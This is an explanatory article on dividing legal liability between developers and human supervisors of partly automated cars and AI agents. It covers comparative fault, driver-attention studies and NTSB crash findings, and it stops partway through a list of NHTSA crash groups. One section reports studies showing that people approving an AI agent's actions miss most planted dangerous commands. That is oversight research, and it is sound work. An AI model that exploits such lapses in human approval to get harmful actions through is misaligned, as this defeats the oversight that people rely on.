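# Dividing liability between the developers of autonomous systems and the people who supervise them

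## The parties, the law they face and how fault is divided

Many machines now do part of a job alone while a person watches and stands ready to step in. A car steers itself along a highway while its driver watches. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, edits a company's database while an employee approves some of its steps. When such a machine hurts someone, courts have to decide how much of the loss falls on the company that built it and how much on the person watching. American courts have mostly applied ordinary accident law, which predates these machines and differs from state to state.

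A crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, involved most of the kinds of parties this section covers. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through a T-intersection into the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

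Tesla is the developer, the company that designs the autonomous system, and the term also fits an AI company. McGee is the supervisor, the person expected to watch the system and step in. Benavides Leon and Angulo are the victims, bystanders who had no say in how the car worked or who supervised it. A case can also involve a deployer, the business or person that puts the system to use. McGee bought the car for himself, so he was both deployer and supervisor. When a company runs self-driving taxis with hired safety operators, the company is the deployer and the operators are the supervisors. This split matters to a victim because an employer usually has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, and it usually has more money than they do.

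### Who has the job of watching

A supervisor's duty to other people depends first on which part of the job the system leaves to the supervisor. For cars, the common vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016. It sorts driving features into six levels. A Level 0 feature only warns the driver or helps for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does. Level 1 features steer or control speed, and Level 2 features, known as partial automation, do both. Through Level 2 the human is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", in the words of a chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). A Level 3 feature does all the driving under limited conditions, but the human must take over on request. A Level 4 feature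 also works only under limited conditions, but it does not require the human to take over. A Level 5 feature does all the driving under any conditions.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the important one for liability, because the duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system. Under the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation*, a carmakers' guide, a Level 2 driver must supervise whenever the system is on and be ready to take control "with or without warning". From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, and SAE International counts avoiding crashes as part of that task.

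Suppose a car hits a truck that has stalled in the lane ahead. At Level 2, the driver was responsible for seeing the truck, whatever the software did, and a claimant suing the developer has to explain why the design is also to blame. At Level 3, detecting the truck was the system's job, and the driver is at fault mainly if the system alerted the driver to take over in time and the driver did not respond.

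The levels describe the role a design gives a person, but people do not always perform that role. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a version of J3016, says that a driver who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver". J3016 is not a safety standard or a liability rule. A car can meet the definition of Level 2 and still be dangerous, and Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, cautions that "driving" may have a broader meaning in law. In the Key Largo case, both sides accepted that a Level 2 driver is responsible for what the vehicle does, but the judge still sent the claim against Tesla to a jury.

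### Careless people and defective products

Victims of such a crash have two main routes to compensation. One is negligence, the general law of carelessness, which they can use against a supervisor, a deployer or a developer. At its core, as Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws* explains, the person suing has to show that the other side was less careful than the situation called for, and that the injuries came from that lapse. Lawyers usually break the claim into four elements:

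- Duty: the defendant owed the victim some care, as every driver does to people near the road.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of due care, the level of precaution the law demands in the circumstances.
- Causation: the breach brought about the harm, and the link between them is close enough for the law to count.
- Damage: the victim suffered a real loss.

A driver who looks at a phone instead of the road has clearly breached the duty of care. A developer can be negligent too, for example by releasing software it barely tested, but the victim has to prove what people inside the company did or failed to do.

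Strict product liability removes that burden. The American Law Institute, a group of lawyers, judges and scholars that writes influential summaries of the law, endorsed the rule in 1965, and the vast majority of states have since adopted it. Under the 1965 text, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". That text covers harm to the "user or consumer", which would leave out a pedestrian. The Institute's 1998 version covers harm to "persons or property" in general, and Florida courts regularly hear claims from people who neither bought nor used the product.

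A seller is strictly liable only if the victim shows that the product had a defect. Open Casebook points out that people also get hurt by products that work exactly as they should, and the seller owes nothing for those injuries under this rule. The 1998 text recognises three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a badly soldered camera in one car out of thousands. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court threw out a $215,380 award over a truck's rear axle because the trial judge had not told jurors that the truck must have deviated from Ford's own specifications. Without that instruction, the jurors might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative. Driving software rarely fits the manufacturing category, since every car with the same version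 runs the same code and that code works as written. Disputes over supervised systems are therefore mostly about design and warnings.

A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Florida law, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida summarises it, does not require a manufacturer to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows. It also normally does not treat a warning's bad wording as a cause of the injury if the user never read the warning, unless the manufacturer's own fault kept the user from reading it. This is hard on bystanders, whose claims can depend on whether someone else read the warning.

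A design defect is a flaw shared by every unit of a product. Florida courts use two tests for it, and plaintiffs may rely on either or both.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Brand names and advertising become evidence under this test because they shape what buyers expect.

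Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The dispute is then about engineering questions, such as whether the system could have refused to switch on outside its operational design domain (the roads and conditions for which it was designed), or whether a better way of checking the driver's attention existed and what it would have cost. CALI notes that the 1998 text is controversial partly because it seems to require every plaintiff to produce an alternative design, rather than treating such a design as one kind of evidence among others.

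The risk-utility test also brings strict liability closer to negligence than the name suggests. Foreseeable risks and reasonable designs are negligence concepts, and in the 1998 definitions the phrase "all possible care" remains only for manufacturing defects. But the victim of a bad design still does not have to show which engineer or manager was careless.

Both tests depend heavily on foreseeability, which is often the central issue for supervised machines. A manufacturer may have to guard against foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong use that it could have expected. If a developer can predict that people will stop watching a system that nearly always works, then one lapse of attention can be both the supervisor's breach and a risk that the developer should have designed for. Developers answer that no law requires a foolproof product. They can cite Florida courts, which hold that a manufacturer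 is not an insurer against every foreseeable accident and need not choose the safest possible design, as long as its design is not unreasonably dangerous.

The plaintiff must also prove causation, by offering evidence that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the developer wins. Tesla argued that McGee, who by his own account was looking down for his phone, was the only cause of the Key Largo crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida left that question to the jury, because an act can be a legal cause of an injury without being the only cause or even the primary one.

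### Splitting the loss

When a supervisor and a developer have both caused the harm, jurors in most states assign each a percentage of the responsibility, a method called comparative fault. Florida's statute, in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), applies this method to strict liability and product claims as well as to ordinary carelessness. Jurors therefore have to compare the supervisor's inattention with the product's flaw and assign percentages that total 100, and the statute gives them no formula for this.

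In a hypothetical case, a partly automated car injures a bystander who did nothing wrong and loses $1 million. The jury puts 70% of the fault on the supervisor and 30% on the developer. The supervisor has $25,000 of insurance and no other assets.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share of the damages. The developer pays $300,000. The supervisor owes $700,000 but can pay only $25,000, so the bystander recovers $325,000 and is left $675,000 short.

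Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* explains that under joint and several liability each defendant can owe the whole amount, however small its share of the fault. The bystander can collect the full $1 million from the developer. The developer may then pursue the supervisor for the $700,000, but it will get $25,000, leaving it with a net loss of $975,000. Some states use an intermediate rule, described in the law-school handout *comparative negligence*, that divides the share of a party who cannot pay among the other parties. Because the victim is blameless and the developer is the only solvent defendant, this rule would also leave the developer with the whole shortfall.

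The percentages of fault therefore don't determine on their own what each party pays. In both versions the jury blamed the developer for 30% of the harm, but joint and several liability more than tripled the developer's bill. The case for several liability is that nobody should pay for another's wrong. The case for joint and several liability is that when the supervisor can't pay, someone has to bear the loss, and it should be a party that helped cause the injury rather than the person who suffered it. How each rule affects the care that developers and supervisors take is a separate, economic question.

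Florida has chosen several liability, and a defendant there can also ask the jury to assign fault to people the victim never sued. The defendant must name or describe the absent person and prove that person's fault by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). If our bystander settles with the supervisor for the $25,000 and sues only the developer, the jury may still assign 70% of the fault to the supervisor. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025) goes further and requires the court to fix a percentage of fault for everyone who contributed to the harm, including people who are insolvent, immune from suit or unidentified.

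If the supervisor is the one injured, with the same $1 million loss and 70% of the fault, recovery depends on the state. Under pure comparative fault, the rule in California, New York and some other states, the supervisor recovers 30% of the loss, or $300,000. By Justia's count, over 30 states use a modified rule that bars recovery by anyone whose own fault reaches or exceeds about half, so the supervisor gets nothing there. A few states still bar claimants who were at fault to any degree. The table shows what the supervisor would recover from the developer in a negligence suit.

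| Supervisor's share of fault | Pure rule (California) | Barred above 50% (Florida) | Barred at 50% (Georgia) | Barred by any fault (Alabama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the modified rules, a single percentage point of fault can decide whether the supervisor recovers anything. If a Florida jury raises the supervisor's share from 50% to 51%, the award falls from $500,000 to zero, so a developer sued by its own customer has a strong reason to fight over that point. The law has been moving toward such rules. Florida adopted its bar in 2023, and Louisiana gave up the pure rule for incidents from January 1, 2026, as the law firm Liskow explains in *Louisiana's New Comparative Fault Law* (2026). The bar does not affect claims by bystanders who were not at fault, so with the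 same car, lapse and division of fault, a developer can owe a pedestrian $300,000 and its own customer nothing.

### Punishment, crime and investigation

The sums discussed so far are all compensation. Punitive damages are awarded on top of it, and the Florida Supreme Court has said they are meant to punish the defendant and deter similar misconduct by it and others. Florida sets a higher standard of proof and fault for them, requiring "clear and convincing" evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and for a carmaker that means a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Punitive damages can be much larger than the compensation. In August 2025 the Key Largo jury found Tesla 33% at fault and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, a verdict still on appeal in July 2026, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026),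 from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

In a criminal case over the same crash, a prosecutor acts on the public's behalf to punish an offence and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This is a much heavier burden than in an ordinary civil claim, where the standard is "more likely than not". A driver can therefore be acquitted and still owe the victim money.

The National Transportation Safety Board (2021), a US federal agency, investigates crashes to identify one or more "probable causes" and recommend ways to prevent similar accidents. Its investigations have no opposing parties and, under its regulations, do not serve to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". No courtroom standard of proof applies to them. If the Board lists both a driver's inattention and a carmaker's design as causes of a crash, it does not assign either party a percentage of the fault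 or make either one liable.

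## What a human supervisor can and cannot do

Whether a supervisor took due care depends on what a careful person in the same position could have done. A supervisor can prevent a harm only if they can see the problem, understand it and act in time, and have the authority to act. Someone who fails any of these conditions is a nominal supervisor, formally responsible but with little ability to prevent the harm.

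An office worker who approves an AI agent's changes to a customer database may be unable to stop it from deleting records. The worker cannot see the problem if the agent's log leaves out the delete command, and cannot understand it if the log shows the command but the worker does not read code. The agent may also run the command before the worker reaches that line, or the worker may spot the mistake early but have no permission to stop the job. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment built around a drone crash, in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

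*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list but groups knowledge of the situation under "epistemic access" and influence over the outcome under "causal power". It then adds two conditions about the person, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on that definition, ties self-control to keeping one's attention on the task. The two added conditions matter for liability because a driver with a clear view, good brakes and plenty of time can still fail to supervise if their attention drifts or they do not care to look. Much of the argument between developers and supervisors is about how far the driver is to blame for drifting attention.

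### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of the problem in process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually includes noticing when the automation fails. Earlier experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

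Operators' skills also fade, so someone who has only watched for months may be clumsy at the controls. They have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, whereas a person who must step in at once acts on minimal information.

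Bainbridge's remark that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" refers specifically to a company that installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for some decision, then asks a human to judge whether the computer decided well. That fits a person checking an AI agent's work better than it fits a driver, who can usually recognise a stopped truck without help. The half-hour limit on sustained attention also doesn't carry over neatly to driving, because a road changes more than a quiet control panel.

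Later researchers distinguished complacency, which is watching a machine less closely because it usually works, from automation bias, which is accepting a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. In a car, the competing task is often using a phone. A developer can argue that the driver brought the phone along, and a victim can answer that the system made it easier to pick up.

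### How drivers change over a month

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have observed this on real roads. For *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), they lent Volvo S90 sedans to 29 Boston-area drivers for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts coded video of highway driving for activities that take both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Because Volvo updated the software twice during the project, the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent on these activities.

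| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with the system on than when driving manually. In the second two weeks they were more distracted with it on, as one would expect if trust grows with each uneventful hour. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

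The samples are small. In the second fortnight, groups A and B drove only 1.0 and 0.6 hours with Pilot Assist on the highways studied, and group A's rise was not statistically significant. Group C had newer software, did more highway driving and received training that stressed the system's benefits, so the study cannot show which of these made its drivers different. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, in an earlier analysis of group A, drivers were more than 12 times as likely after a month to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually, but the starting rate was very low. In the 2024 analysis, group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its later time with Pilot Assist.

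### Reminders and cameras

Most partial automation systems issue reminders when they detect inattention. A second study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 14 first-time users of partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then issued louder alerts, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

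Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings and usually responded within about three seconds. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent and escalations 64% less frequent. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. Around the alerts, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. The reminders therefore got drivers to nudge the wheel without making them watch the road more. The sensor also often failed to detect hands on the wheel, since about half the warnings went to drivers who had at least one hand there.

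A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention, but it can also miss distraction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined one such camera system after two crashes in 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars and killed three people. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a brief glance at the road was enough to reset the timer for the distraction alert. The driver in the San Antonio crash looked away repeatedly, with only minimal glances back. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object in the same line of sight. In the Philadelphia crash, this would have let the driver use a phone without an alert.

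Owners seem willing to accept cameras that monitor their attention. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten drivers with Subaru's version kept it on most or all of the time, and most believed it made them safer. Another survey suggests that steering design matters. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that drivers whose systems allow small steering corrections without switching off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-off in situations that make most drivers nervous. Both surveys rely on what drivers say, and drivers may be wrong about the safety benefit or act differently from how they say they would.

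### Seconds and feet

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to respond. Takeover time is the interval between a system's request that the driver take control and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on it in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In one earlier analysis they discuss, the average across published studies was 2.72 seconds, with individual study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from those data. They point out that a minority of drivers take far longer than average, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for some.

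At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second. Once the driver brakes firmly, at an assumed 0.7 g, the car needs another 183 feet to stop. The distances at which a stalled car becomes visible, 300 and 600 feet, are also assumptions chosen for illustration. The slowest time in the table is the average for older drivers who had been reading and faced no urgent danger.

| Takeover time | Feet travelled before the driver acts | Feet needed to stop | Stalled car visible at 300 feet | Stalled car visible at 600 feet |
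|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 seconds | 104 | 287 | Stops 13 feet short | Stops 313 feet short |
| 2.72 seconds | 247 | 430 | Hits it at about 52 mph | Stops 170 feet short |
| 4.33 seconds | 394 | 577 | Hits it at 62 mph | Stops 23 feet short |

At 300 feet, a second and a half separates a near miss from a crash at 52 mph, but at 600 feet all three drivers stop. Whether a driver could have acted in time therefore depends on the road, the light and the speed.

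The table's figures are based on drivers braking fully from their first input, which overstates how well they take over. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that a fast takeover can still be a poor one, with abrupt braking or a large swerve.

It also assumes that the system asks for help. At Level 2 the software may not recognise the hazard, in which case it sends no request. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls this a silent failure, and cites experiments in which distracted drivers responded more slowly and strayed from their lane more often after one. Its real examples include the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car that had a safety operator at the wheel. After a silent failure, the driver effectively cannot begin to respond until they look up. In the later weeks of the Volvo study, distracting activities with Pilot Assist on lasted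 16 to 20 seconds on average. At 62 mph, a hazard visible from 600 feet is less than 7 seconds away. Drivers presumably glance up during a long activity, but one who does not can miss all the time an attentive driver would have used to stop.

### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Supervisors of AI agents usually work at a screen, where they are often asked to approve or reject the agent's next action. Human checks of some kind are common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

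*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software and running commands on a user's computer. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate only counts how often users stepped in, for any reason, and does not measure how many errors went unnoticed. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

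*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which is less reassuring about manual approval than Anthropic's earlier figures. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they do scrutinise some kinds of request.

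To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, although they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

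An independent experiment shows that people can miss errors while feeling sure of their work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers warned participants that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, and in some tasks they planted a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants missed 43 of the 71 planted defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

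Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. These results bear on the second condition, understanding. A deployer who asks an employee without the relevant expertise to approve an agent's work may have created a supervisor in name only, even if that employee has used the tool often.

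How well a supervisor catches errors also depends on how the agent presents its work. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long log of its steps, and that a redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output, so that a deployer can see when a reviewer has stopped catching them and order a break or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors may be easier to justify if the deployer discloses the practice and prevents the errors from doing damage. Anthropic's vendor prevented damage by changing only the text that testers saw.

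Findings like these also bear on foreseeability. A developer whose own test found that approvers caught about one dangerous command in seven would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a user approving one.

### Inability, induced inattention and recklessness

Developers can reasonably reply that many supervisors could have prevented the harm and chose not to look. In both Ford crashes, the driver of a car ahead had just steered around the stationary vehicles. In the Tesla study, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, each of which required ignoring the full sequence of alarms. One regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said of accepting output unchecked, "I know I am doing it." Research on average attention does not excuse someone who knowingly took the risk.

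The same interviews include the opposite case, a user who might not notice the lapse when busy. The evidence therefore supports distinguishing three situations that the law may treat differently.

A supervisor is unable to prevent a harm if a careful person in the same position could not have prevented it. One example is a driver who first sees a stalled car at 300 feet and needs 2.72 seconds to respond. Due care does not require the impossible, so this driver may have breached no duty, and the victim has to claim against the developer or deployer. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed anyway a "moral crumple zone".

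Induced inattention occurs when a supervisor could have acted but had stopped watching, and the system's design or reliability made that more likely. The Volvo drivers who grew more distracted over the month are an example. Each could have put the phone down, but a developer could also have foreseen the lapse, so a jury may blame both the driver and the developer.

Recklessness means consciously taking a serious risk, for example by driving drunk or deliberately defeating a safeguard. It justifies assigning the supervisor a larger share of the fault and can expose them to punitive damages or prosecution. The developer may still be liable, because some reckless use is foreseeable.

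One supervisor can fit more than one description. NTSB found that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by substance use, was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and had disengaged from driving, probably because of a phone and overreliance on the automation. The speeding and impairment point to recklessness, while the overreliance is what one would expect from the Volvo study. The San Antonio driver, who was looking at the car's infotainment screen, is closer to induced inattention. George McGee's reach for a dropped phone could be argued to fit either description. Records of how long the hazard was visible, which alerts the system gave, and how the person had responded to earlier alerts help to settle such arguments.

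## How crash investigators divide the causes

Two US federal agencies collect records of this kind after serious crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses them to find probable causes, but it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can order a manufacturer to recall cars with a safety defect and fix them at its own expense. Neither agency awards damages to victims.

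NHTSA begins most defect investigations with a preliminary evaluation. If that produces enough evidence, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, which the car news site Electrek describes as the last procedural step before NHTSA can demand a recall. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one.

As NTSB explains, a federal statute forbids using any part of its report on an accident in a civil suit for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". The report would otherwise be valuable to someone suing a carmaker, because jurors would probably trust a neutral federal investigator more than a hired expert. Lawyers can still use the measurements and vehicle data that investigators publish separately from their conclusions, but they have to find their own experts to interpret them. One practical reason for the rule is that carmakers take part in these investigations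 and supply much of the technical information, and they would be more guarded if a jury could see the report.

The wording leaves room for argument when a report on one crash is relevant to a later one. A plaintiff may want to use the earlier report to show that the carmaker already knew of a danger. The Key Largo crash, for instance, happened 19 months after the NTSB published its first recommendations about Autopilot.

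### The driver and the design in six crashes

The table compares NTSB's findings on six crashes of partly automated cars. NTSB separates the probable cause itself from factors that merely contributed.

| Crash | What people did | What NTSB found about the design |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 (Tesla) | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver was inattentive and relied too much on the automation | Contributed to the overreliance by permitting "prolonged disengagement from the driving task" |
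| Culver City, California, January 2018 (Tesla) | Driver was inattentive, relied too much on the automation and used it against Tesla's guidance | Part of the probable cause: Autopilot let the driver disengage |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 (Tesla) | Driver was distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on the automation | Part of the probable cause: Autopilot steered out of the lane. Contributed: weak driver monitoring |
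| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 (Tesla) | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver was inattentive and relied too much on the automation | Contributed: Autopilot "permitted disengagement by the driver", and Tesla did not limit where it worked |
| San Antonio, Texas, February 2024 (Ford) | Driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too much on the automation | Contributed: the system's "inability" to detect and respond to a stationary car |
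| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 2024 (Ford) | Driver was impaired, distracted and speeding, and misused the automation | Contributed: "inadequate integration" of speed management with the automation |

In the Williston crash, a truck turned left across a highway and Joshua Brown's Model S hit it at 74 mph, with no sign that he had tried to brake. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the system had "worked as designed" but gave the driver "far too much leeway", according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). Under product law, that is a complaint about design rather than manufacturing.

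In Culver City, a Model S on Autopilot ran into a fire truck parked on a freeway. The driver's conduct was much like Brown's, but this time NTSB included Autopilot's design in the probable cause itself. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), NTSB's report on the Mountain View crash that killed Walter Huang, went further by listing Autopilot's steering first and the driver's failure to respond second. NTSB probably chose that order because Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and toward a barrier, whereas the other cars failed to stop for something in their way.

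The Delray Beach crash closely resembled the Williston crash. A truck crossed the road, and the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot did not react. NTSB again listed the design as a contributing factor, but it was more specific about who should have changed it. It found that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the conditions for which it was designed, and that NHTSA had not developed a way to verify that carmakers built in acceptable safeguards.

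NTSB gave design its largest role in the two 2018 crashes and afterwards went back to calling it "contributing", but its criticism became more detailed. In 2017 it faulted Autopilot for letting a driver disengage from driving. In 2026 it faulted Ford for failing to connect BlueCruise, its partial automation system, to a feature that reads the speed limit and adjusts the car's cruising speed to it. BlueCruise worked without that feature, and even with it on, a driver could set the car to cruise 20 mph above the limit.

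The NTSB also learned that Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it worried that false alarms could make a car brake suddenly for an overpass or a road sign. Both cars in the 2024 crashes were going faster than 70 mph. Automatic emergency braking was still on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to react to a stationary target in such conditions, so the driver was in effect the only reliable protection against a stopped car.

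The owner's manual did not specifically state that the cruise control would not respond to a stationary vehicle at those speeds, which could support a claim for inadequate warnings. But causation would be hard to prove, because the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash and that both drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and steer away.

Ford replied publicly, in a CNN report carried by KVIA, that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is a good answer to the charge that something broke, but it does not address whether Ford chose an unsafe design, the criticism Sumwalt had made of Tesla nine years earlier. Neither probable cause includes NTSB's criticisms of Ford's driver-monitoring camera, so someone who read only those two statements would miss much of the case against the design.

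### Keeping the system off unsuitable roads

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers build in safeguards to stop drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. According to Goldin's summary in *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, the NTSB reasoned that a risk of misuse remains unless the system restricts its own operation. Warnings leave the driver to decide when to use the system, and Brown had used Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's warnings.

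By February 2020, all six companies except Tesla had replied to NTSB. During the Delray Beach investigation, Tesla told NTSB that limits of this kind do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable to use. The SAE levels give this argument some support, but the risk-utility test depends on whether a reasonable and safer design was available, and the levels do not establish that.

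Ford, which was not among the six companies because it sold no Level 2 cars in 2017, later limited hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps. NTSB praised this limit because it does not rely on drivers to obey a manual. A plaintiff who has to show a reasonable alternative design could cite it as an example.

A road restriction might have prevented the Delray Beach crash, but it could not have prevented the Ford crash in San Antonio, because both Ford crashes happened on highways where hands-free mode was permitted. Ford also left a gap, because the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

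### NHTSA's changing view of Autopilot

NHTSA investigated the Williston crash before NTSB did. It opened a defect investigation on June 28, 2016, and NTSB learned the circumstances of the crash from that investigation. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the investigation covered 43,781 cars and closed on January 19, 2017. NHTSA found no defect in Autopilot's design or performance. It calculated that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* (2017) told its readers, mostly truckers, that Brown's inattention was to blame.

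Eight months later NTSB concluded that the same design had contributed to the crash. The two conclusions are compatible because NHTSA had asked whether it had grounds to pursue a safety defect, while NTSB had asked what would have prevented the death.

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, its staff had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had reported that Autopilot was in use. They set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too thin, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

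- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autopilot's steering by accident.

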